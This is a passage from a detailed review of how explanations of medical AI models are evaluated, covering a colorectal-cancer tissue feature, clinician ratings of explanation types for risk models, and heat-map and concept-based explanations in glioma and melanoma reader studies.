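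The comparison may also have improved the concept. Reitsam and colleagues found TAF in 45 of 138 SARIFA-negative tumours from a public collection. Overall survival tended to be shorter for these 45 patients than for the other 93, though not significantly (p = 0.22). Direct contact may therefore be the part of TAF that is linked to survival, and the cluster may have mixed it with similar-looking tissue. But a comparison this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

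Direct contact is also easier to define than nearness, for which nobody has set a maximum distance. This may be why most later studies have scored SARIFA. In *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA), tumour immune microenvironment, and survival*, Tapiainen, Sirniö and colleagues (2025) tested it in two groups of Finnish patients, and they describe this as the first validation by an independent team. In *Stroma areactive invasion front areas (SARIFA) in 1,298 pT3/pT4 colorectal cancers*, Foersch, Harb and colleagues (2025) studied German patients whose tumours had all grown through the bowel's muscle. The table gives hazard ratios for death from colorectal cancer.

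| Patients | Kappa | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapiainen and colleagues, 1,063 in Central Finland | 0.80, average for eight raters | 3.56 (2.83–4.48) | 1.75 (1.35–2.25) |
| Tapiainen and colleagues, 771 in Oulu | Same test | 3.72 (2.70–5.12) | 2.09 (1.43–3.05) |
| Foersch and colleagues, 1,298 in Germany | 0.92, two raters | 3.72 | 1.73 (1.37–2.19) |

Only three of the eight Finnish raters were pathologists, so SARIFA also seems fairly easy to learn. It is more common in advanced cancers, so much of its raw association with survival disappears after adjustment, but a substantial part remains. Severe tumour budding was a stronger sign in the German study, with an adjusted hazard ratio of 4.08.

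Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, combined seven groups totalling 5,932 patients and found an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.77 (1.55 to 2.01) for death from the cancer. Lao, Tian and Guan (2026), in *The Association of SARIFA with Poor Prognosis and Aggressive Tumor Phenotypes*, included other cancers, such as stomach cancer, and found a hazard ratio of 1.52 for death from any cause. They rate the certainty of that evidence as moderate.

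All the colorectal studies in the first of these analyses looked back at past patients, and it is still unclear whether SARIFA should change anyone's treatment. Reitsam and Märkl's team describe a Dutch study in which treatment after surgery helped SARIFA-positive patients and had little or no benefit for the others. Such a difference would help in deciding on chemotherapy, but it wasn't statistically significant.

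### Whether the survival model relied on it

The Monza study tests a claim about cancer. The pathologists used microscopes and the patients' outcomes came from hospital records, so the result would have been the same if the survival model had never used TAF. Only the first study provides evidence about whether TAF faithfully describes the model.

The R² values are correlations between the model's score and clusters from a different network, and the model doesn't use those clusters. If TAF usually occurs alongside something else that raises the score, such as poorly formed glands, it could have a high R² without contributing to the score. The scores for individual patches are better evidence, because the model gave TAF patches high scores without input from any other tissue. But each patch contains tumour cells, fat and whatever lies between them, and the patch's score doesn't show which of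 these raised it. Removing the TAF patches could show how much they contribute to a patient's score, and editing the fat out of a patch could help show whether the tumour's contact with fat affects the score.

Other models seem to respond to something similar. Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, examined a survival model they had earlier trained on patients from south-western Germany. SARIFA-positive tumours had 8.4 times the odds of a high-risk classification, after adjustment for depth and lymph node spread. SARIFA status, depth and lymph node spread together explained 30% of the variance in the score. The researchers describe most of their findings as correlative, so the same caution applies.

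This recurrence is a form of stability that the intensive care features lacked. Wulczyn and colleagues also repeated the clustering with different patients and got similar TAF patches. The concept has now recurred in new data, in association with another model's scores, and in the work of human observers, although its boundaries changed each time. There is much less evidence of this kind for the other 199 clusters.

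### Years for one concept

Wulczyn and colleagues published the feature in April 2021, and the results from Monza appeared in March 2023. In between, two specialists had to read all the tumour slides from 258 patients who had surgery between 2013 and 2015. Without archived cases, the researchers would have had to wait years for enough deaths. This work validated one concept out of 200. Researchers had picked it because it was visually distinctive and had the strongest association with the score, so its success is weak evidence of how many others would pass.

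Even this concept isn't ready for routine use. L'Imperio and colleagues say it still needs a standard scoring system and tests at more hospitals. In 2024, Reitsam and Grosser's team knew of no tissue feature first discovered by deep learning that had entered routine practice.

The protocol also suits some concepts better than others. Pathologists can learn to recognise TAF from pictures because it is visible in the tissue. A feature that combines creatinine, urea and urine output over several hours would be harder to teach, although clinicians could try to recognise it in charts. The recognition test needs only a few hundred examples and no outcomes, so researchers could run it on dozens of concepts and reserve the slower scoring of whole patients for the concepts that people can learn to recognise.

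## Clinicians comparing explanations of the same risk prediction

Pathologists could check TAF against deaths, but a nurse or doctor who sees a risk estimate on a ward has only the explanation shown beside it. Developers can explain the same estimate in several ways. In three recent studies, researchers asked clinicians to compare different explanations of a single model's predictions.

Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of dying in hospital at 40%. One screen explains this with a bar chart of laboratory values, and another with a paragraph of reasons. Both show the same estimate from the same model, so if clinicians rate the paragraph higher, the model's accuracy can't be the reason. This comparison is better controlled than the one between San Francisco's readmission models, which had equal AUCs but used different features. However, the chart and the paragraph still differ in length,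 layout and faithfulness to the model, and a rating reflects all of these.

### Four explanations of a mortality model

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, trained a neural network to read intensive care admission notes and predict which patients would die in hospital. It was right for about 88% of test patients. Always predicting survival would have been right for about 90%, because only one patient in ten died, though the network did identify some of the deaths. Hou and Wang explained its predictions in four ways:

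- LIME changes or removes words in the note, records how the prediction moves, and highlights the words that mattered most for each outcome.
- Attention highlights mark the 30% of words with the largest attention weights, the internal numbers that set how much each word contributes as the network processes the note.
- Similar patient retrieval shows the three most similar past patients who had the outcome the network predicts.
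- For written reasons, GPT-4 reads the note and gives the top three reasons for and against the predicted outcome.

The 32 participants came from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. Twenty-five were nurses and three were physicians. Most had over five years' experience. They saw one example of each method, in random order, and rated how understandable, reasonable and useful it was. They then ranked the four methods and commented on them.

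| Explanation | First choices | Common praise | Common complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | 15 | Intuitive (16 people), accurate (15) | Some weak reasons, no figures for confidence |
| LIME | 12 | Highlights matched their own thinking (14) | Some irrelevant or repeated words |
| Similar patients | At most 5 | Helpful for clinical tasks (7) | Poor matches or highlights (14) |
| Attention highlights | 0 | Simple single colour (9) | Irrelevant words (21) |

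Hou and Wang describe a strong preference for written reasons, but only three more participants chose them first than chose LIME, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ratings are better evidence of a preference. No participant gave the written reasons a negative rating for how understandable or reasonable they were, and 18 agreed that the written reasons increased confidence, compared with 12 for LIME.

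Hou and Wang used "accurate" for comments that an explanation matched the clinician's expectations and thought processes, so the term refers to plausibility here. One participant approved of a highlight on "cardiac" because "my brain thinks those are important too".

Hou and Wang didn't show that the written reasons reflected how the network made its predictions. GPT-4 was given the note and the predicted outcome but had no access to the network. If the network had relied on a quirk in how the hospital writes its notes, GPT-4 couldn't have detected this and could still have written three sensible medical reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that even a language model's explanation of its own prediction can be convincing without reflecting what influenced it. Hou and Wang acknowledge that other researchers have questioned the fidelity of explanations produced by a separate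 model, so they included attention highlights, which come from the network's own workings. Participants liked the highlights least, and several objected to those on words such as "of" and "with". Such highlights may be noise in the method or a sign that the network used odd cues, and the ratings don't show which.

Similar patient retrieval returns only patients who had the predicted outcome, so a clinician could see three similar patients who died even if most similar patients had survived. Yet participants said this method and the written reasons increased trust the most.

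### Attributions, counterfactuals and rules

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, studied a network that predicts whether a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Thirty-nine clinicians from two American academic health systems completed the study: 21 nurses, 17 physicians and one person who gave no role. Each reviewed five synthetic patients, all at high risk, and began by ranking the five measurements that best indicated the danger. They then saw three explanations in random order:

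- An attribution explanation scores how much each measurement, at each time, raised or lowered the risk.
- A counterfactual explanation shows a small set of changes that would take the patient out of the top 5% of risk, such as a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less added oxygen and higher blood pressure.
- A rule-based explanation lists conditions that are enough to keep the patient in the top 5%, whatever the other measurements are. One rule combined a heart rate above 92 with fast breathing, added oxygen and a lactate level above 1.4.

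After each explanation, participants rated from −2 to +2 how far they agreed that it had increased their trust in the predictions, that it had increased their understanding of the model, and that they understood the explanation itself. They could also revise their ranking, and the researchers counted how many measurements changed place.

| Average result | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
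| Increased trust | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Measurements that changed place | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution ranked first on all four measures, and its leads were statistically significant but small. On the three opinion questions, its lead was about 0.2 points after adjustment for the order of the explanations, the case and the participants' backgrounds. This is equivalent to one answer in five moving up by one step.

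At the end, participants answered the same questions about each type of explanation in general. Attribution's leads on these three questions were no longer significant, partly because there were only a fifth as many answers. Its adjusted lead on trust was slightly larger than before, at 0.24. But on ease of understanding, rules now scored almost as high as attribution (0.82 against 0.85).

The count of changed rankings is a valuable addition because it records what clinicians did rather than what they said. However, the task favoured attribution charts. Participants had to list five measurements, and these charts showed five to seven with scores, while the other two types showed 3.8 on average. Because the attribution charts nearly answered the question, they were likely to change more answers. There was also no correct ranking, so the count can't show whether the changes were improvements.

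Participants' written comments differed much more between explanations than their ratings did. Fifteen of 24 comments on attribution were positive, compared with four of 23 on counterfactuals and five of 25 on rules. Yet the average ratings of counterfactuals and rules were above zero. Perhaps people with complaints were more likely to comment, or perhaps participants were willing to agree that even an explanation they disliked had helped a little.

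Participants also never rated these predictions without an explanation, so they had to estimate themselves how much the explanation had changed their trust. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* compared predictions with and without explanations, and found that adding an explanation didn't significantly change clinicians' satisfaction, trust or understanding.

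### What interviews add to ratings

Haas and colleagues compared the same three types of explanation in interviews with twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist. Their model used seven laboratory values to predict decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. Its AUC was 0.93, but the test set had only about 26 observations, and the researchers say the model isn't fit for clinical use.

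All 15 participants saw explanations of the same prediction for one patient. The attribution explanation used SHAP, which calculates each value's average effect on the prediction across many combinations of the other values and shows it as a bar. The counterfactual explanation was a table of three "what-if" versions of the patient. The rule used two laboratory values to place the patient in the 67% to 100% risk band. Twelve participants ranked SHAP first, and ten ranked the rule last.

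The interviews also showed that six of the 15 participants at first misread the three what-if rows as a series of measurements over time. Twelve of the 15 made positive comments about how the table helped them understand the prediction, so at least three of those who misread the rows also praised the table. On a rating scale, those three might have counted simply as satisfied users.

Clinicians could also have given an explanation a high score for usefulness while drawing a dangerous inference from it. One cardiologist liked the counterfactuals because they showed which treatments would lower the patient's risk. Another warned that the row with higher haemoglobin might lead someone to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong step. As with diabetes and readmission, changing a value that predicts risk doesn't necessarily change the risk. One cardiologist also said that a sodium level of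 155, shown in the table, would be incompatible with life.

Nine participants responded positively about SHAP when the interviewers asked what each explanation revealed about the reliability of the prediction. But a SHAP chart only shows how the values add up to the estimated risk, not how often such estimates are right.

Participants' reasons also show that matching medical knowledge can count for or against an explanation. One cardiologist approved of SHAP because it ranked NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, first, as the cardiologist would have guessed. Ten participants thought the two-value rule was too simple or uninformative. The internist already knew what it contained and said, "I don't need the AI to restate it."

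One of the two interviewers had helped develop the prototype, which may have made participants more polite. The interviewers first asked how much each explanation improved participants' understanding, which presumes that it did. The interviews used only one patient and one example of each method, so participants may have been reacting to that particular table or rule rather than to the method in general.

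### Where the preferences agree

Explanations that score individual words or measurements did well in all three studies. Attribution and SHAP came first, and LIME was a close second. In another study, *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*, clinicians found a SHAP heat map the most useful of three visual explanations for intubation predictions. Many clinicians wanted more than one type of explanation, including 18 of Brown and colleagues' 39 participants and eight of the 15 in the interviews. The cardiologists often suggested SHAP for a quick overview, with counterfactuals available for difficult cases.

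An explanation can come first among three options and still be unclear. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of hospital staff and found that staff had difficulty interpreting SHAP plots. In the heart failure interviews, seven of the 15 people were also unsure about some part of the SHAP chart, such as its units, although a short explanation usually helped.

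Hou and Wang's participants narrowly favoured text and the cardiologists favoured a chart, but these results may not conflict. Neither Brown and colleagues nor Haas and colleagues compared SHAP or the other attribution charts with written reasons. The only text in their studies was a short rule.

Professional role may also affect how clinicians judge explanations. In Brown and colleagues' study, physicians rated explanations as more important after using them (their average rose from 1.50 to 1.89), while the nurses' average stayed at 1.0. The researchers suggest that nurses follow set protocols more often and so have less use for explanations. But role had no significant effect on ratings of trust or understanding. Hou and Wang's study had too few physicians for a useful comparison.

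Specialty made a larger difference in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, in which ten Italian clinicians each reviewed ten COVID-19 patients. Infectious disease specialists chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation 72% of the time, while emergency doctors chose it 44% of the time and a decision tree 36%. One emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts used in that specialty. Each group had only five doctors, and agreement was below moderate for every pair of clinicians who rated the same patients (kappa below 0.4).

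The wording of the question could explain some of the remaining differences. In Hou and Wang's study, similar patient retrieval was among the best methods for increasing trust but was the least preferred for clinical use. In the heart failure interviews, most participants ranked the rule last, but their comments on its usefulness were more favourable (11 participants positive, two negative) than their comments on SHAP's (ten positive, four negative). Some thought the rule would suit a discharge letter or a doctor from another specialty. A developer who asked only about usefulness might therefore choose the rule, even though SHAP was the overall favourite.

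### Whether clinicians reward fluency and familiarity

Critics can object that these ratings measure how smoothly an explanation reads and how much it resembles things clinicians already use. Participants' comments support this. One participant in Hou and Wang's study, where most participants were nurses, compared the written reasons to a nurse's note. Cardiologists liked SHAP partly because it was a bar chart. A busy doctor can read a familiar format faster, but familiarity doesn't show whether the explanation is right.

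Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested the effects of content and format separately. They explained a cancer risk calculator to medical students and members of the public with SHAP, shown as a chart, and with a simpler method, shown as either a chart or sentences. The simpler method resets one risk factor at a time to a healthy value and reports the change in risk. The sentences scored higher than the SHAP chart on comprehension and trust, but the simpler method's chart did not. Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often the critical factor. The sentences may still mislead readers. In one example, the effects add up to about 108 percentage points for a patient whose total risk is 32%, because the method measures each effect separately.

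In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), clinicians accepted a model's advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came with SHAP alone or no explanation.

Other experiments show that people's stated opinions may be a poor guide to their understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used five questions adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, the questionnaire on which Haas and colleagues based their interviews. The answers correlated strongly with one another, at 0.65 to 0.83, but at no more than 0.24 with participants' ability to predict the AI's decisions. Even when only 55% of the explanations were correct, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when all were correct. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people learning about Social Security reported satisfaction with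 "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. These participants weren't clinicians, who may be harder to satisfy. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts found vague explanations more convincing, while clinicians diagnosed skin disease best from the prediction alone.

The three clinician studies had only limited safeguards against this problem. All varied the order of the explanations and told participants how to read them. Brown and colleagues used standard visual formats, counted changes in rankings and warned that self-reports may not match objective measures. Haas and colleagues asked participants for reasons, which revealed the misreadings. None of the studies reports including a fluent explanation that was deliberately wrong. Hou and Wang screened out examples with obvious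 errors, which made the comparison fairer but removed a chance to see whether participants would notice them. Hou and Wang could have added written reasons based on another patient's note, and Haas and colleagues could have shown some participants a SHAP chart with its bars attached to the wrong laboratory values. These controls would work like the swapped labels suggested for the intensive care features.

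In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, five of the ten predictions each clinician saw were wrong. The clinicians still agreed with the model 86% of the time on average, and the two most sceptical about AI agreed 90% of the time. The wrong predictions may have been for borderline patients, where agreeing with the model would be understandable. The clinicians didn't give their own decisions before seeing the model's prediction, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the explanations had changed anyone's mind.

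## Doctors testing image explanations for brain tumours and melanoma

In one study of brain tumours and another of melanoma, researchers recorded doctors' diagnoses of each image, first without help, then with a model's prediction, and then with an explanation as well. They also collected the doctors' opinions, so it is possible to compare how much doctors valued the help with how much it improved their diagnoses.

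### Sixteen heat map methods for one tumour model

Gliomas are brain tumours graded by how aggressive they are, and the grade affects treatment. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) trained a network to tell high-grade gliomas from lower-grade ones on MRI scans, and it was right about 88% of the time. Each patient has four types of MRI image, and doctors don't use them equally. One neurosurgeon described spending 90% of the time on T1C images, which use a contrast dye.

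The researchers explained the network's predictions with 16 standard methods for making heat maps. Some calculate how much a slight change to each point in the scan would change the prediction. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the results of this calculation over many slightly altered copies of the scan. The other methods include LIME, which here alters parts of the scan instead of words.

Six neurosurgeons (five residents and a fellow) rated how closely the highlighted areas matched their own clinical judgement, which is a direct question about plausibility. Jin and colleagues also wrote a formula that scores plausibility automatically:

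plausibility score = Σₘ (importance of image type m × share of its highlighting inside the tumour) / Σₘ (importance of image type m)

The importance of an image type is how much the network's accuracy depends on the tumour in images of that type. Suppose T1C has an importance of 0.8 and 60% of its highlighting falls inside the tumour, while one other type has an importance of 0.2 and 30% of its highlighting falls inside. The score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.54.

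The researchers tested faithfulness in two main ways. On real scans, they deleted the parts that a map marked as important and measured how much more accuracy the network lost than when they deleted parts at random. They also trained a second network on artificial tumours, so that they could find out exactly what it relied on. Round tumours were low grade and irregular ones high grade. The tumour's shape always matched the grade in the T1C image, but only 70% of the time in FLAIR, another type of image. When the two conflicted, the network followed T1C 99% of the time, so a faithful map should highlight the tumour in the T1C image and nothing else. The researchers scored the maps with the same formula, giving all the importance to T1C.

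The table shows seven of the 16 methods. A higher number is better in every column.

| Method | Neurosurgeons' rating | Automatic plausibility | Deletion test | Artificial tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| DeepLift | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Gradient | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
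| LIME | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The neurosurgeons liked SmoothGrad best, but it came second to last on the artificial tumours. Guided Grad-CAM came second on that test, but the neurosurgeons rated it only 0.1. Across all 16 methods, their average ratings correlated only weakly with faithfulness, at about 0.27 for the artificial tumours and −0.19 for the deletion test.

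The ratings are weak evidence, though. The neurosurgeons apparently saw maps for only two scans, one that the network had graded correctly and one incorrectly. They also hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.16), and ratings this noisy would correlate weakly with almost any other measure.

The faithfulness tests don't agree with each other either. LIME did best on the deletion test but came 13th on the artificial tumours, and the correlation between the two tests across the 16 methods is close to zero (−0.05). Some disagreement is expected because the tests used different networks and images. But a developer who chose a method for its faithfulness alone would choose a different one depending on the test.

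The automatic plausibility score, by contrast, had a correlation of about 0.7 with the artificial tumour test. Both give higher scores to maps that highlight the inside of the tumour, and the second network did use the tumour. When a model relies on what doctors expect, a plausible map and a faithful map look much the same. The difference matters when a model relies on something else, and the artificial tumours couldn't test that case.

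Jin and colleagues also asked whether doctors could use a map's plausibility to recognise a wrong prediction. For 12 of the 16 methods, plausibility scores differed significantly between right and wrong predictions, but the scores overlapped too much for a doctor to rely on the difference when looking at a single map. The neurosurgeons nevertheless tended to assume that the maps were completely faithful, and accepted or rejected the network's prediction according to how sensible its map looked.

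### Whether the heat maps improved diagnosis

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues recruited 35 neurosurgeons across Canada, 21 of them residents, for a larger study, *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024). Each read up to 25 scans and decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most severe grade, or a grade II or III glioma. They answered three times for each scan, first on their own, then after seeing the model's prediction, and again after seeing a heat map. The model was right for 22 of the 25 scans, while answering "glioblastoma" every time would have been right for 18.

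In the table, the first row averages the neurosurgeons' individual scores, and the other two count decisions.

| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Right when the model was right (670 decisions) | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| Right when the model was wrong (89 decisions) | 50 | 42 | 43 |

Seeing the model's prediction made the neurosurgeons significantly more accurate, but only because the model was usually right and they moved towards its answers. They changed 44 decisions after seeing the prediction, always to match it, and eight of those changes were mistakes. The heat map led to 13 further changes, nine of them correct, but its effect on average accuracy wasn't significant (p = 0.35). Even with both the prediction and the heat map, the neurosurgeons were no more accurate than the model alone, which had an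 accuracy of 88%.

A useful explanation should help most when the model is wrong, by giving the doctor a reason to reject its answer. After seeing the heat maps, the neurosurgeons restored only one of the eight correct answers they had abandoned to follow the model. This result comes from three scans that the model graded wrongly, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of error. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues acknowledge that the neurosurgeons may have been reluctant to change their minds because they had already answered twice before seeing the maps.

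The researchers chose SmoothGrad for the maps as the most faithful of the 16 methods, citing their group's *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (2023). In the 2022 results, however, it ranked fourth on the deletion test and 15th on the artificial tumours. It may still have been the best choice for the new model, but the study does not reliably show what a highly faithful explanation can do.

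The neurosurgeons gave the maps an average of 6.1 out of 10 for matching their clinical judgement, but they disagreed widely about every map. One map for a wrong prediction averaged 6.65, while one for a correct prediction averaged 3.13. The researchers have doubts about the recorded grade of the tumour in the higher-rated map, so the model may have been right about it.

Interviews suggest that the maps were of limited help because they showed which areas were important to the model's prediction but not what made them important. One neurosurgeon wondered whether a highlighted area was necrosis (dead tissue) in the middle of the tumour, then noticed a larger area of necrosis that the map had left unmarked. Even a perfectly faithful map could leave a doctor unsure why some areas were marked and others weren't.

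When asked before each map whether they wanted to see it, 23 of the 35 neurosurgeons said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans, and five never did. They were more likely to want a map when they disagreed with the model. Their average trust in the model rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw its accuracy figures, and was 6.6 after they had used its predictions and maps. The final ratings were more spread out, so using the model seems to have raised some doctors' trust and lowered others'.

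### The argument over plausibility

In the position paper *The XAI alignment problem* (2023), Jin, Li and Hamarneh argue against using plausibility to measure an explanation's quality. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) holds that comparing an explanation with doctors' expectations gives no useful information about how the model works, because those expectations come from medicine and not from the model.

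Under the plausibility formula for gliomas, for example, a program that coloured in the tumour on every scan without consulting the network would get a perfect score. If a network had learned to recognise a mark left by one hospital's scanner instead of the tumour, a faithful map of it would score close to zero, even though the hospital would need to see that map most.

Pursuing plausibility can also make it harder for doctors to catch wrong predictions. Neurosurgeons who reject a prediction when its map looks odd will catch errors only if maps look odd mainly when the network is wrong. If a developer selects or trains explanations to look sensible, the explanations of wrong predictions will look sensible too. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that people want an explanation to help them understand how the model reached its decision, not to persuade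 them that the decision is right, and concludes that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue.

Others defend plausibility by arguing that people can't use an explanation that makes no sense to them. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats plausibility as a prerequisite for understanding an explanation, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, keeps it as a criterion because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. But an explanation such as the asthma rule can be clear even though it contradicts what doctors believe.

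A better defence of familiar reasons is that doctors can check them against the patient. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, trained a model to give the kind of reasons dermatologists give. They accept that it may miss patterns people don't notice, but they think reasons that doctors can verify are worth more when the disease is this dangerous. If the model reports black dots at the edge of a mole, a dermatologist can look for them rather than judge only whether the reason sounds sensible. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, similarly value explanations because they let physicians check predictions against established knowledge and notice when a model relies on an artefact.

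This defence works only if the explanation is faithful, so the two sides are closer than they appear. Jin and colleagues (2022) also wanted plausibility to help doctors judge predictions, provided that researchers establish faithfulness first. The remaining practical question is whether doctors make better diagnoses when they get familiar reasons they can check.

### A model that gives dermatologists' reasons

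*Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers on explainable models for skin cancer. Seventeen used images to explain predictions, and only eight used text in terms that dermatologists know.

Chanda and colleagues describe the trouble with an image alone. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious sign in the highlighted area will assume that the model used it, when the model may have used a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same place. They built their model to name the sign as well as its location:

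1. They compiled a list of ten characteristics of melanoma, such as black dots at the edge or thick branched lines, and eight characteristics of nevi (ordinary moles), such as having only one pattern and one colour.
2. Fourteen dermatologists, who knew the correct diagnoses, chose the characteristics that explained each of 3,611 images and marked where they were.
3. A network learned to predict the characteristics instead of the diagnosis.
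4. The system diagnoses melanoma if the network detects at least two melanoma characteristics.

This is a concept bottleneck model with a fixed rule in place of a trained final step. The researchers also trained the network to look where dermatologists look:

training error = error on the characteristics + 10 × (1 − overlap between the network's heat map and the dermatologists' markings)

Clinicians saw a sentence naming each characteristic, with the words "strong evidence" or "some evidence", and an outline around the relevant part of the mole.

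Giving these reasons did not make the model less accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on melanomas and nevi, was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network. Its heat maps were about 36 times as strong inside the mole as outside it, compared with four times for the ordinary network.

The text reports what determined the diagnosis, because the diagnosis follows from the detected characteristics by a known rule. The outlines, by contrast, come from Grad-CAM, one of the methods in the glioma comparison. Training pushed them towards the dermatologists' markings, which partly explains why they resemble those markings. Chanda and colleagues checked the outlines' faithfulness by scrambling the highlighted pixels and measuring the change in the model's output, and they report that the explanations were faithful.

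A fixed rule doesn't guarantee good concepts, however. The model's most common reason for calling a mole harmless was "melanoma simulator", a label from the list for nevi. It had learned this from one of the 14 dermatologists, who had chosen that label for most of the nevi. The explanation was faithful to the model, but many clinicians in the later study disagreed with it.

Chanda and colleagues describe the model's reasons as strongly aligned with those of clinicians. On a scale where 1 is complete overlap, the characteristics that the model and a clinician chose for the same image overlapped by 0.27 on average, and those that two clinicians chose overlapped by 0.28. Agreement between the model and clinicians was therefore low, but about the same as agreement among clinicians.

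### Accuracy, confidence and trust among 116 clinicians

The reader study took place in 2022. Of the 116 clinicians who finished it, 82 were board-certified dermatologists, 33 were residents and one was a specialist nurse. Each diagnosed the same 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart.

| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
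| Agreement with the model | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Average confidence (1 to 10) | | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Average trust in the model's decision (1 to 10) | | 6.7 | 7.0 |

As with the neurosurgeons, the model's answer helped and the explanation added little. With explanations, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same, and the average gain wasn't significant (p = 0.34). The clinicians remained well below the model's 81%, so on average they would have done better by accepting its every diagnosis.

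Chanda and colleagues report that explanations significantly raised confidence, by 12.25%, and trust, by 17.52%, but the average scores rose by only about a quarter of a point, or 3% to 4%. The larger figures are probably averages of the percentage change for each image, which exaggerate increases. If a clinician's trust went from 2 to 4 on one image and from 4 to 2 on another, the changes would be +100% and −50%, an average rise of 25%, even though average trust was unchanged.

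Clinicians became more confident in their diagnoses but not measurably more accurate. The published results don't separate confidence in correct and incorrect diagnoses, so they don't show whether the extra confidence went mainly to correct ones, which would still have been an improvement. Trust also didn't vary much with the model's certainty, averaging 6.95 when the model reported strong evidence and 6.96 when it didn't.

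Clinicians' agreement with the model's wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 percentage points when they saw explanations (confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). The interval includes zero, so explanations may not have made clinicians any more likely to follow errors. This result is the most relevant to the argument about checkable reasons, because clinicians who used the reasons to catch errors should have agreed with fewer wrong diagnoses. There is no sign that explanations helped them do this.

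Some evidence suggests that checking works for people who know the terms. Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the magnified examination of skin, tended to gain more from the explanations, though the correlation was only 0.2. Those who rarely performed dermoscopy had the highest accuracy with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell the most when they also saw explanations.

Clinicians also trusted the model more when its reasons resembled their own, as critics of plausibility fear, but the effect was small. Among cases where the clinician and the model both diagnosed melanoma, the correlation between trust and shared reasons was 0.23. For nevi it was −0.1, perhaps because of the "melanoma simulator" label.

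### The eye-tracking study

A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found that dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with the model's diagnosis alone. It tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists, most by webcam and 25 with a dedicated device. Each diagnosed 16 images with the model's diagnosis alone and, at least two weeks later, the same images with explanations. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), or about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.

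The researchers suggest several reasons for the better result. The dermatologists only had to diagnose, without also rating their confidence and trust. The model was more accurate, at 86.5% on images from the same sources as its training data, although it reached only 76.9% on images from a separate clinic. It also showed only its most confident explanation, whereas the earlier version showed weak ones too. But the two studies may be consistent, since both found a small average gain and the difference between 0.9 and 2.8 points could be due to chance.

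The dermatologists' eyes fixed on more points when they disagreed with the model. When they saw only the diagnosis, they averaged 19.6 points if they disagreed and 14.2 if they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. The neurosurgeons were likewise more interested in explanations when they disagreed with the prediction. When the model was wrong, however, explanations made no significant difference to how much the dermatologists looked. Eye tracking also can't show whether someone was checking an explanation or was confused by it.

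Doctors always saw the explanations on their second viewing of the images, so part of the gain could come from seeing the images again. The researchers cite evidence that doctors rarely remember medical images, and clinicians in the earlier study improved little when they saw the images a third time. A group that read the images twice without explanations would have shown how much repetition contributed. Neither melanoma study included false explanations as a control, such as the reasons for a different mole.

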